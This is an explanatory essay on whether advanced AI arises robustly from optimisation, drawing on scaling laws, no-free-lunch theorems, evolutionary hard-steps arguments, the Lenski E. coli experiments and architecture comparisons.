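# Does advanced AI arise reliably from optimisation, or only under particular training conditions?

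## What it would mean for advanced AI to arise robustly

Current artificial intelligence (AI) systems acquire their abilities through training. Engineers write a program with many adjustable numbers, then run a procedure that repeatedly changes those numbers and keeps the changes that score better on some measure. Any process that works this way exerts optimisation pressure. Natural selection is another example, with genes in place of numbers and reproduction in place of a score.

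Researchers disagree about how far optimisation pressure alone would lead to advanced AI, meaning systems able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Some think almost any strong and general optimisation process would produce it given enough computation, while others think it would arise only with particular ingredients, such as the right network design or data. This matters for forecasting because the growth of computing power is a fair guide to when advanced AI will arrive if the ingredients are interchangeable, but if one of them is rare and still missing, the date depends on an invention that nobody can schedule.

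### A training run in miniature

Suppose a model must learn doubling from two examples: the input 1 with the answer 2, and the input 2 with the answer 4. The model is a formula that multiplies the input by one adjustable number, the weight *w*. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are, here as the average of the squared errors. At *w* = 0, both outputs are 0, so the errors are 2 and 4 and the loss is (4 + 16)/2 = 10.

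The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes. At *w* = 0 it equals −10, so a larger *w* gives a smaller loss. Each step of gradient descent moves *w* in the direction opposite to the gradient, by the size of the gradient times a step size that the engineer chooses. With a step size of 0.1, the first step takes *w* from 0 to 1 and the loss from 10 to 2.5. The second takes *w* to 1.5 and the loss to 0.625. Each step halves the remaining distance to the correct weight, 2. The engineer then evaluates the model on an input left out of training. For the input 3, the model with *w* = 1.5 outputs 4.5, but the right answer is 6.

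A large language model is a neural network, a network of simple units whose connection strengths are the weights. Its training follows the same loop with billions of weights. The data are text, and the loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the piece of text that comes next. The training setup is all the choices that go into a training run: the architecture (the form of the network), the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the data, the objective (what the loss rewards), the compute (the total amount of calculation) and the random seed (a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data).

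A network trained only to predict its data is a base model. Developers usually train it further, by fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Some abilities appear before this further training. GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI announced in May 2020, could do new tasks when given a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

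Even the doubling model is robust in some respects and fragile in others. If *w* starts at 5 instead of 0, training still ends at 2. If the architecture changes to a formula that outputs the same number for every input, the best number is 3 and the loss never falls below 1, however long training lasts. Training also fails if the step size is too large. Each step multiplies the distance from the correct weight by 1 minus five times the step size, so with any step size above 0.4, *w* overshoots 2 and lands farther away each time, and the distance grows without limit.

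### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest version of the claim that advanced AI arises from optimisation is that some feasible training setup yields it. One success proves this existence claim, so it is already settled for any capability that present systems have. The robustness claim is that most reasonable setups yield advanced AI at a cost somebody can pay. The equal-cost claim adds that most of them do so at a similar cost.

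The robustness claim needs a formal statement, because "most" and "reasonable" hide a choice. Let *K(s, c)* be the least compute at which setup *s* reaches capability *c*, and let it be infinite if *s* never does. Let *D* be a probability distribution over setups, that is, a list of the setups under consideration with a weight on each. Then the quantity of interest is

*R(c, C; D)* = the probability that *K(s, c)* ≤ *C*, for a setup *s* drawn at random from *D*.

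A capability emerges robustly over *D* if *R* is well above one half at a feasible *C*. The equal-cost claim is about how much *K* varies among the setups that succeed. Researchers often express these differences as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute one setup needs than another to reach the same loss.

In the doubling model, the probability that training produces a capability depends heavily on *D*. Suppose the capability is "outputs within one per cent of the right answer", *w* starts at 0, and the setups have the same task, model and optimiser's rule and differ only in step size. If *D* spreads the step size evenly between 0 and 0.4, training succeeds with probability 63 per cent after ten steps and 95 per cent after a hundred. If *D* spreads it evenly between 0 and 4, the probabilities are 6 per cent and a little under 10 per cent, and further training never raises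 the probability above 10 per cent.

No distribution over AI training setups is obviously the correct one. The setups that researchers would choose today are a narrow range, already filtered by past success because researchers abandon what fails. A high *R* over that range partly reflects this filtering. The set of all programs that a computer could run is too broad, since nearly all of them do nothing useful and *R* is close to zero for a trivial reason. Anyone who asserts or denies robustness therefore has to say which setups count as reasonable before looking at the results. Otherwise, a defender of robustness can dismiss any setup that fails as unreasonable, and no result could refute the claim.

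Advanced AI could also arise robustly even if some designs need more compute than others. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern judged that recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence and carries a memory forward, would probably have worked in place of the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3. On this account, the transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency. If that is right, recurrent networks could have reached the same capability but would have needed more compute.

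### Loss, capability and internal structure

Robustness also depends on what is supposed to stay the same across setups. Loss is the easiest thing to compare, and researchers have fitted scaling laws, formulas for how it falls as compute, weights or data grow. But two models can have nearly the same loss and differ in a capability that any reader would notice. Gwern's example is a sentence about Janelle, who likes ice cream, in which the next word should be "she". A model that handles gendered pronouns perfectly would differ from one that picks "he" or "she" at random by a single letter in an occasional sentence. Gwern puts the gap in average loss at under 0.02 bits per character, while a uniformly random guess has a loss of 8. A comparison of losses could easily miss that gap. For the same reason, a smooth fall in loss does not guarantee a smooth rise in each ability, and there is a dispute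 over emergent capabilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones or later in training.

Systems can match in capability while differing in internal structure. One network might store the sums of all 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 in a table, while another might add digit by digit and carry. Both would get full marks on a test confined to those numbers, but only the second could add three-digit numbers. Such a table is plausible, since Gwern estimates that a network could hold tens of thousands of entries in the space that a general algorithm for addition would take up. So even if many setups reach the same test score, they may not have produced the same kind of system, which matters to anyone who wants to predict behaviour outside the test.

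### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* that all algorithms that search for the highest or lowest value of a function perform the same when averaged over all possible functions. This seems at first to rule out the possibility that advanced AI arises robustly from optimisation.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box holds a 0 or a 1, which makes eight possible arrangements, and the aim is to find a 1 in as few openings as possible. Someone who opens the boxes from left to right succeeds at the first opening in four arrangements, at the second in two and at the third in one. The remaining arrangement contains no 1. Opening the boxes in any other order, however clever, gives the same counts.

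Prediction does no better. If the first two boxes each held a 1, the remaining arrangements are 111 and 110, and betting that the pattern will continue is right in only one of them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) generalises this count. With *n* inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* inputs already observed, *k* to the power *n − m* functions fit the observations, and equal numbers of them give each possible output at any new input.

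Their paper also applies the count to selection, using an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed answer, from 0 to 18, to each of 19 possible inputs. Every day brings one input, and only the creatures with the right answer survive. After three days, all the survivors have the right answers to the three inputs so far. If the initial population contained every possible function in equal numbers, the survival rate on a new input on the fourth day is still one in 19, which is chance. Although selection killed every creature that gave a wrong answer, it produced no ability beyond the cases it had tested. The population would do better only if functions of the kind the environment rewards had been more common in it from the start. In machine learning, the corresponding tendency of a learning system to favour some solutions among all those that fit its data is called an inductive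 bias.

The theorem therefore rules out an optimiser that succeeds on every possible problem, but not one that succeeds on every problem people care about, because it averages over all functions with equal weight. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that, for a finite set of equally likely functions, all algorithms perform equally well on average exactly when every reshuffling of a function's values over its inputs gives another function in the set. They argue that practical classes of problem are unlikely to meet this condition. In the boxes example, the condition fails if the values never fall from left to right. Only 000, 001, 011 and 111 can then occur, so the right-hand box holds a 1 in three cases out of four and the left-hand box in one.

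Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, turn this into a general reply. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Nearly all strings of random bits are incompressible. The chance that a program 20 bits shorter than such a string can produce it is below one in 500,000. Real datasets compress heavily, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks have a matching simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards functions with short descriptions. In one experiment they took tables of data from unrelated fields, such as advertising clicks and airline delays, laid out each row as a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on these images. The networks predicted well, even though their architecture is designed for pictures, where neighbouring pixels are related,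 and neighbouring columns in these tables were not. This is evidence that one inductive bias can serve many problems, though the experiment only tested classification of tables, which is far from advanced AI.

Two objections limit the reply. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that an uneven distribution of problems favours an algorithm only if the algorithm is aligned with that particular unevenness. If the values in the boxes fell from left to right instead, starting at the right would be the worst choice. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to the idea that learning works because the world is simple. They write that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that the world's simplicity then cannot also explain the success. They add that the simplicity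 of a function depends on the language used to describe it, and that some of the simplicity in datasets may come from the way people collect and arrange them. If so, the data that humans prepare are one of the ingredients. The theorem leaves open the empirical question of what share of the setups people might try have a bias that fits real problems well enough.

### The case for scale and the case for invention

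In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that methods that can use more computation eventually outperform the rest, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. His evidence is the history of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built human knowledge of the subject into their systems, and each time a more general method that used more computation overtook them. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and search combined with learning from self-play did the same for Go some twenty years later. Since Sutton wrote, as Ebtekar and colleagues note, convolutional networks for vision have largely given way to designs with even less built-in structure.

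Gwern's strong version of the scaling hypothesis goes further. It holds that once researchers have a scalable architecture, they can simply train larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to lower the loss. Gwern argues that most of the early fall in loss comes from learning letter frequencies and spelling, followed by grammar and associations between words. After that, a model can remove its remaining errors only by grasping facts, causes and other people's motives. Matthew Botvinick's team at the AI company DeepMind was surprised to find its agents learning how to learn, whichever architecture it used. Gwern quotes him as saying, "You can't stop it." Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern judged that the hypothesis had held up.

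The opposing position is that progress depended on particular inventions and particular data. Gwern calls one version of it the weak scaling hypothesis and attributes it to DeepMind as of 2020. In this version, each component of intelligence can be scaled up, but only after somebody finds the right algorithm for it. Another early dissenter, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which linked Sutton's view to newcomers who would rather add computing power than design specialised structure.

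The scaling side's statements give this position some support. The strong hypothesis begins "once we find a scalable architecture", so it assumes that one invention has already been made. Botvinick's remark applies to systems that have a memory shaped by reinforcement learning and are trained on a series of related tasks. Data can also be decisive. In the video-game experiments that Gwern cites, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, and only agents trained on thousands began to cope with new ones. Sutton compares general methods that won with hand-built methods that lost, but leaves out the general methods that also lost, so his history cannot be used to estimate what share of general methods succeed.

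Much of the disagreement then depends on how many substitutes each ingredient has and what they cost. Suppose a substitute for the transformer exists but needs a thousand times the compute. If the price of compute halves every two years, a budget that pays for the transformer today will pay for the substitute in about twenty years, so inventing the transformer saved about twenty years. If the substitute needs only twice the compute, the invention saved two years. If no substitute reaches the capability at any price, cheaper compute never makes up for not having the transformer.

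## What the evolution of intelligence shows

Natural selection is the one optimisation process that has produced human-level intelligence, and it has no foresight. Several thinkers have concluded that engineers, who can plan, should be able to do the same. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers has made a similar argument.

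Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, lay out the reasoning in four premises:

- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it was not hard for evolution.
- If it was not hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

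The argument's conclusion is that engineers will build human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom accept the premise that human intelligence evolved and are willing to grant the premise that people soon do things that are not extremely difficult. They examine the two premises in between.

Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* treats evolution as an upper bound on how difficult a problem is for engineers. People have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which were relatively hard for evolution, because people use theory and foresight while evolution works through random changes to what already exists. But the size of this advantage varies from problem to problem, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. Anyone who already believes that engineers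 can solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution does not need the argument.

The premise that intelligence was not hard for evolution is more troublesome. By "not hard", Shulman and Bostrom mean that a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. They contrast this with a case in which workable designs are so rare that evolution finds one on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The premise is therefore a claim that intelligence arises robustly, across planets rather than training setups. Earth is a single success, which proves only that intelligence can evolve.

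### Why our existence is weak evidence

We were also bound to find that intelligence evolved on Earth. However rare intelligence is, every civilisation will find that its own planet produced it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in places where observers exist.

Suppose there are a trillion planets with life, and two equally likely hypotheses about how often such planets produce human-level intelligence. On the easy hypothesis, one in ten does, which makes 100 billion civilisations. On the hard hypothesis, one in a billion does, which makes a thousand. If a spacecraft visited one of these planets at random and found a civilisation, the easy hypothesis would become 100 million times as likely as the hard one. But humans observe Earth because they evolved on it. The probability that a civilisation finds intelligence on its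 own planet is 1 on both hypotheses, so finding it on Earth leaves them equally likely.

This result requires a large universe. If only a thousand planets had life, the chance that any civilisation existed would be about one in a million under the hard hypothesis, so the existence of even one would count heavily against that hypothesis.

The calculation also assumes a particular rule for reasoning about one's own existence, which philosophers dispute. One rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), tells people to treat themselves as picked at random from a reference class of observers, such as all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that one's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails,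 a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Before looking at the room number, a person who uses SSA thinks heads and tails equally likely, while a person who uses SIA thinks tails 100 times as likely, because tails creates 100 times as many people. If the room number is 10 or lower, the SSA reasoner then gives heads a probability of 100/101, and the SIA reasoner thinks heads and tails equally likely.

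For the trillion planets, SIA multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in our situation. If civilisations are equally populous, this again makes the easy hypothesis 100 million times as likely as the hard one. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case the factor is 10^1000, which would outweigh almost any biological evidence for hardness. SIA makes extreme hardness almost impossible to believe, but it does not favour intelligence that evolves as easily as possible, because we live on an old planet with no visible aliens, and very easy evolution would make that situation less common.

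Many people think this conclusion is too strong to draw from so little biological evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. People who accept SIA can accept that too, and for them the selection effect does little to weaken the evolutionary argument.

People who use SSA without SIA need other evidence. This can come from traits that were not required for their own existence, such as echolocation. If echolocation evolves on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with observers, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the higher figure by 100. Evidence can also come from the timing of events in evolution.

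### Hard steps and the age of the Earth

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion. Humans therefore appeared about four fifths of the way through the available time. If intelligence usually took a hundred million years to evolve, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet.

In 1983, when he thought the Earth had about five billion years left, the physicist Brandon Carter argued from this kind of timing that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. He saw no reason why the typical time should match a star's lifetime, and he ruled out a much shorter time because we arrived so late. If he was right, most suitable planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do must produce it within their star's lifetime.

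*Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) calls a step in evolution hard if it would eventually happen by chance but probably not in the time available. Carter's example is throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen.

Suppose intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order, within a window of length *T*. Each step has a small and constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete. On the rare planets where all *n* happen in time, every way of placing the *n* dates in the window is about equally likely. The dates divide the window into *n* + 1 gaps, counting the one before the first step and the one after the last, and each gap has the same average length:

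average gap = *T*/(*n* + 1).

The average date of step number *m* is therefore *mT*/(*n* + 1). With a window (*T*) of six billion years and five hard steps (*n*), the average gap is one billion years, so the last step comes on average after five billion years, leaving one billion.

The average gap does not depend on how hard the steps are. The economist Robin Hanson explained this with an example about picking locks, simplified here to two. Suppose a person has one hour to pick two locks by trial and error, one after the other. The first takes ten hours on average and the second takes a thousand. About one attempt in 20,000 succeeds. In the successful attempts, the first lock opens after about 20 minutes on average and the second about 20 minutes later. Someone who heard only about the successes could not tell that the second lock was a hundred times harder.

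Carter estimated that there were between four and eight hard steps on the way to humans. He favoured five if the whole process happened on Earth, or six if life began on Mars. His candidates were the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilisation.

The timing also makes it unlikely that human intelligence needed dozens of hard steps. The probability that *n* hard steps all fall in the first four fifths of the window is 0.8 to the power *n*, which is 21 per cent for seven steps and about 1 per cent for twenty. Human intelligence could still have needed a few hard steps, and any of them could have been almost arbitrarily improbable.

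Under the same model, if there were seven hard steps and the emergence of humans was the last, the probability that any of the other six fell in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees is below 1 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since then. This is relevant to AI because it suggests that the evolution of an ape's brain into a human's did not require a series of improbable changes.

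The same mathematics has been better tested in medicine. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the model was introduced in 1953 to describe how cancer develops, which requires several mutations. Researchers have confirmed that the timing follows a power law, and they sometimes use it to infer the number of hard mutations. Doctors also see people who never develop cancer, whereas nobody has observed the planets where evolution stalled.

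### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, humans arrived late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for them.

Mills and colleagues' main example is oxygen. The atmosphere contained almost none for roughly the first half of the Earth's history. Long-term human habitation needs at least 53 per cent of the present level, judging by the highest permanent settlements, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth for only the last 9 per cent or so of its history. Carter treated the environment as fixed and could not think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists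 can identify several possible reasons for such a delay.

Mills and colleagues also question the usual evidence that particular steps were improbable, which is that each seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without leaving a trace, or the first lineage to make it may have filled the niche or changed the environment so that no other lineage could repeat it. They give the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors permanently incorporated a photosynthetic bacterium into the cell some 90 to 140 million years ago. The ancestors of plants and algae had done the same thing independently more than a billion years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had died out in the distant past, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise them as a second case.

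Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They acknowledge that five popular candidates for hard steps, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to be likely. If most planets with photosynthetic life never build up enough oxygen, intelligence still depends on an improbable step, but a geological one rather than a biological one.

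Carter had already considered oxygen in 2007. He thought it more plausible that the rise in oxygen was itself a result of biological hard steps than that it set an independent timetable. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, develops a compromise in which hard steps trigger slow changes to the planet, and the next step cannot happen until those changes are complete. If the delays add up to *D*, the average date of the last step becomes

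(*nT* + *D*)/(*n* + 1).

Watson takes *T* as about 5.7 billion years and has humans appearing 80 per cent of the way through, at 4.6 billion years. Without delays, four hard steps fit best. With delays of 1.5 billion years, the average date is 4.3 billion years for two steps and about 4.7 billion for three, so the best fit lies between two and three. Watson's preferred candidates for the steps before humans are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of cells with nuclei.

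Astronomers may eventually be able to test these views. If the step to oxygen-producing photosynthesis was hard, planets where life has made the atmosphere rich in oxygen should be extremely rare. Mills and colleagues expect such planets to be common among Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson suggests looking for oxygen together with methane, since chemistry without life can also produce oxygen.

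Engineers building an AI system can skip most of the disputed steps, such as the origin of the cell nucleus and the oxygenation of the atmosphere. A possible hard step between the first nervous systems and humans matters more for AI. Oxygen levels do not settle whether there was one, because even on Mills and colleagues' figures, there was enough oxygen for humans for about 400 million years before any appeared. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, so he counts the emergence of humans as an unlikely step.

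### What other intelligent animals show

In convergent evolution, separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait. It is useful here because the selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved in our ancestors, but not that it evolved anywhere else.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do, and they show memory, visual communication and tool use. The common ancestor of humans and crows lived about 300 million years ago. Crows make tools from sticks and leaves, pass on ways of using them, and deceive one another to protect hidden food. One crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. The common ancestor of humans and elephants lived about 100 million years ago.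 Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and pass the mirror test, in which an animal recognises its own reflection. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that places elephants on a level with non-human great apes.

Apes are weaker evidence for convergence, because humans and chimpanzees shared ancestors until about six million years ago and probably inherited much of their intelligence from them. Octopuses are the most independent case. Taken together, these cases suggest that complex learning, memory and tool use are unlikely to have needed extraordinary luck once the first nervous systems existed.

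All of them, however, inherited neurons from a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom note that such nervous systems evolved only once, so, given the selection effect, their origin could have required any amount of luck. The ancestor may also have had some less visible feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes similarly evolved in many lineages with very different anatomies, but all use opsins, proteins inherited from a shared ancestor. If the first neurons had an equally important feature, octopus intelligence shows only that evolution could build on it repeatedly.

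Convergence is even less informative about the final step, because no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. An octopus's brain might work in a way that does not extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program can beat every human at chess without being a step towards general intelligence. Shulman sets out three possibilities that fit the evidence:

- Human-level intelligence evolves relatively easily once an animal has a primitive nervous system.
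- There is a hard step between the intelligence of crows, apes or octopuses and that of humans.
- The common ancestor had an unusually extensible nervous system, which we observe because we could not have existed without it.

The lack of a second species with human-level intelligence does not prove that there was a hard step, because the first such species may prevent others from appearing by taking over the niche for intelligent tool users. Mills and colleagues add that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our close relatives, although researchers still dispute whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. They also argue that nearly every component of human intelligence has precursors in other animals, but this does not show that the combination was likely.

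### Rerunning evolution in the laboratory

Nobody can rerun the history of the Earth, but in 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began a much smaller experiment in evolution with twelve parallel runs. Each run was a population of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* founded from the same ancestral strain. Each day his laboratory moved a sample of every population into fresh liquid. The populations had the same conditions and differed mainly by chance, like training runs that differ only in their random seed.

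The liquid contained some glucose, which the bacteria ate, and a larger amount of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved the ability to use the citrate. By generation 31,500, one population had, and it then grew much larger.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested two explanations for how a population of *E. coli* evolved the ability to use citrate, in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*. The decisive mutation might have been extremely rare at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations. The researchers restarted evolution from samples frozen at different points in the population's history. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples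 from the first 15,000 generations. Later samples evolved the ability significantly more often. Some earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

A change in conditions made the same innovation routine. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main or only food. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, and the first necessary mutations appeared in as few as 12 generations. The experiments show that an outcome can be rare under one form of selection and common under another, even when the starting organism is almost the same. However, one bacterial trait is weak evidence of how often intelligence evolves.

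Digital evolution gives a similar result. In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a system in which short computer programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for memory and processor time. Ray himself wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. Evolution soon produced parasites of 45 instructions, which used their neighbours' copying code. It then produced programs that resisted the parasites and programs that exploited them. However, Tierra did not produce ever more complex organisms. Much of its later evolution was towards shorter programs that copied themselves more efficiently.

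Avida, a later system, also rewards programs for solving problems. Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami (2003), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, gave programs extra processor time for performing nine logical operations. The most difficult was to compare two strings of binary digits and mark the positions where they matched. This operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded it alone. Its evolution therefore depended on the intermediate successes the researchers had chosen to reward.

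Neither experiment produced anything close to an animal's ability to learn. This is only weak evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, because the experiments were tiny compared with nature. An Avida population contained 3,600 programs, whereas the Earth has around 10^19 insects.

### How much computation evolution used

In a second version of the evolutionary argument, engineers would produce intelligence by running evolution on computers. This requires at least as much computing power as natural selection had. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that amount from the number of neurons in the animals alive at any time.

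Shulman and Bostrom start with 10^19 insects and give each one 100,000 neurons, as in a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. They multiply by ten to allow for other animals, which makes 10^25. Simulating a neuron takes from about one operation per second in a very coarse model to about ten billion in a very detailed one. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the total by a billion. They give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, although their inputs multiply to about 10^34 at the lower end. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10^16 operations per second. At the rate of improvement they assumed, a century of progress would raise that to about 10^31.

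Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a report on when AI might transform the economy. Her central figure was about 10^41 operations in total. She assumed that nervous systems had been evolving for about a billion years, or roughly 3 × 10^16 seconds, and that all the relevant animals together performed about 10^25 operations per second. That rate equals some 10^21 animals at a time, each with about as much computing power as a nematode worm. Her total is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, which is 10^34 operations per second for a year, or about 3 × 10^41 operations.

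Engineers might need far less computation than evolution did to produce intelligence. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as immune defences and parasites' ways of evading them. Mutations that had always been lethal also kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they could not tell whether the factor would be 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25.

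Other considerations raise the figure. Both estimates count the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their bodies and surroundings. Engineers would have to build a substitute for the detailed physical world in which evolution took place, though a much simpler one might be enough. Both estimates also assume that Earth's history is typical. If only one planet in a million went from the first nervous systems to human-level intelligence, reliably repeating the process would take about a million times as much computation, or 10^47 operations on Cotra's figures.

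## Changing the architecture

Engineers can test the effect of architecture by training two networks that differ only in their design. Most large language models are transformers, so the main question is how much more compute another architecture would need to match their results.

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it uses attention, which compares the current token with all the earlier ones and draws information from those that are relevant. Every earlier token stays available, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons. A recurrent network keeps only a memory of fixed size instead of making these comparisons. Before the transformer, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) was a leading recurrent design.

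Several newer designs, like recurrent networks, need relatively little computation. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state forward, and *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Linear attention achieves the same rate of growth by simplifying the comparisons. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that linear attention is equivalent to a recurrent network. A single linear-attention unit that works with lists of 64 numbers has a memory of 64² + 64 = 4,160 numbers, however long the text is. Hybrid models combine layers of full attention with layers that need less computation.

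### Coefficients and exponents

To compare architectures, researchers train models of each design at several compute budgets. At each budget they look for the combination of model size and amount of text that gives the lowest loss. They then fit a scaling law to the results, which Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write as

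*L(C)* = *E* + *A*(*C*/*C₀*)^(−γ).

*C* is the compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and *L(C)* is the lowest loss the architecture reaches with it. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss. *C₀* is a reference budget that the researchers choose. When *C* equals *C₀*, the bracket equals 1, so the coefficient *A* is the reducible loss at the reference budget. The exponent γ sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows.

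Suppose γ is 0.1, which is close to what several studies find. Using ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^10 = 1,024 times the compute.

Now suppose that a second design has the same *E* and γ, but its *A* is 10 per cent higher. To match the first design, it must lower its reducible loss by a factor of 1.1, which takes 1.1^(1/γ) = 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as much compute. The reference budget and the target loss don't enter this calculation, so a difference in *A* alone multiplies the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

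A difference in the exponent has a growing cost. Suppose two designs have the same loss at *C₀*, but one has an exponent 1.2 times as large as the other's. If the better design's compute rises by a factor *x*, its reducible loss falls by a factor *x*^(1.2γ). The other design's compute must rise by a factor *y* such that *y*^γ = *x*^(1.2γ), which gives

*y* = *x*^1.2.

For a millionfold rise, *x* is 10^6 and *y* is 10^7.2, or about 16 million, so the worse design then needs 16 times as much compute as the better one. It needs four times as much after a thousandfold rise and 63 times as much after a billionfold rise.

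An architecture could also have a higher minimum loss, like the constant formula in the doubling example, and then no amount of compute would make up the difference. Scaling researchers usually assume that all designs share the same *E*, because *E* is meant to describe the text. If that assumption is right, every design that follows the law can reach any loss above *E* with enough compute, and the dispute is about how much compute each design needs.

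### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of language models fix the exponents, so that changes to the architecture or the data mostly alter the coefficients. They split the loss into separate sources of error:

*L* = *c*_τ/τ^(1/3) + *c*_m/*m* + *c*_ℓ/*ℓ* + *L₀*.

*L₀* is the irreducible loss, and the three numbers written with *c* are coefficients.

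The term with τ comes from incomplete training. Liu and Gore measure training time, τ, by adding up the step sizes so far. A language model's last operation is softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. Often one token is almost certain to come next, and training must push its probability close to 1. The gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1, so training slows down. On Liu and Gore's account, this part of the loss falls as τ^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times the training time.

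The term with *m* comes from the network's limited width, *m*, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token at each layer. Language models represent many more features of text than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap and interfere. Researchers call this superposition. Two random directions in a space of *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the interference.

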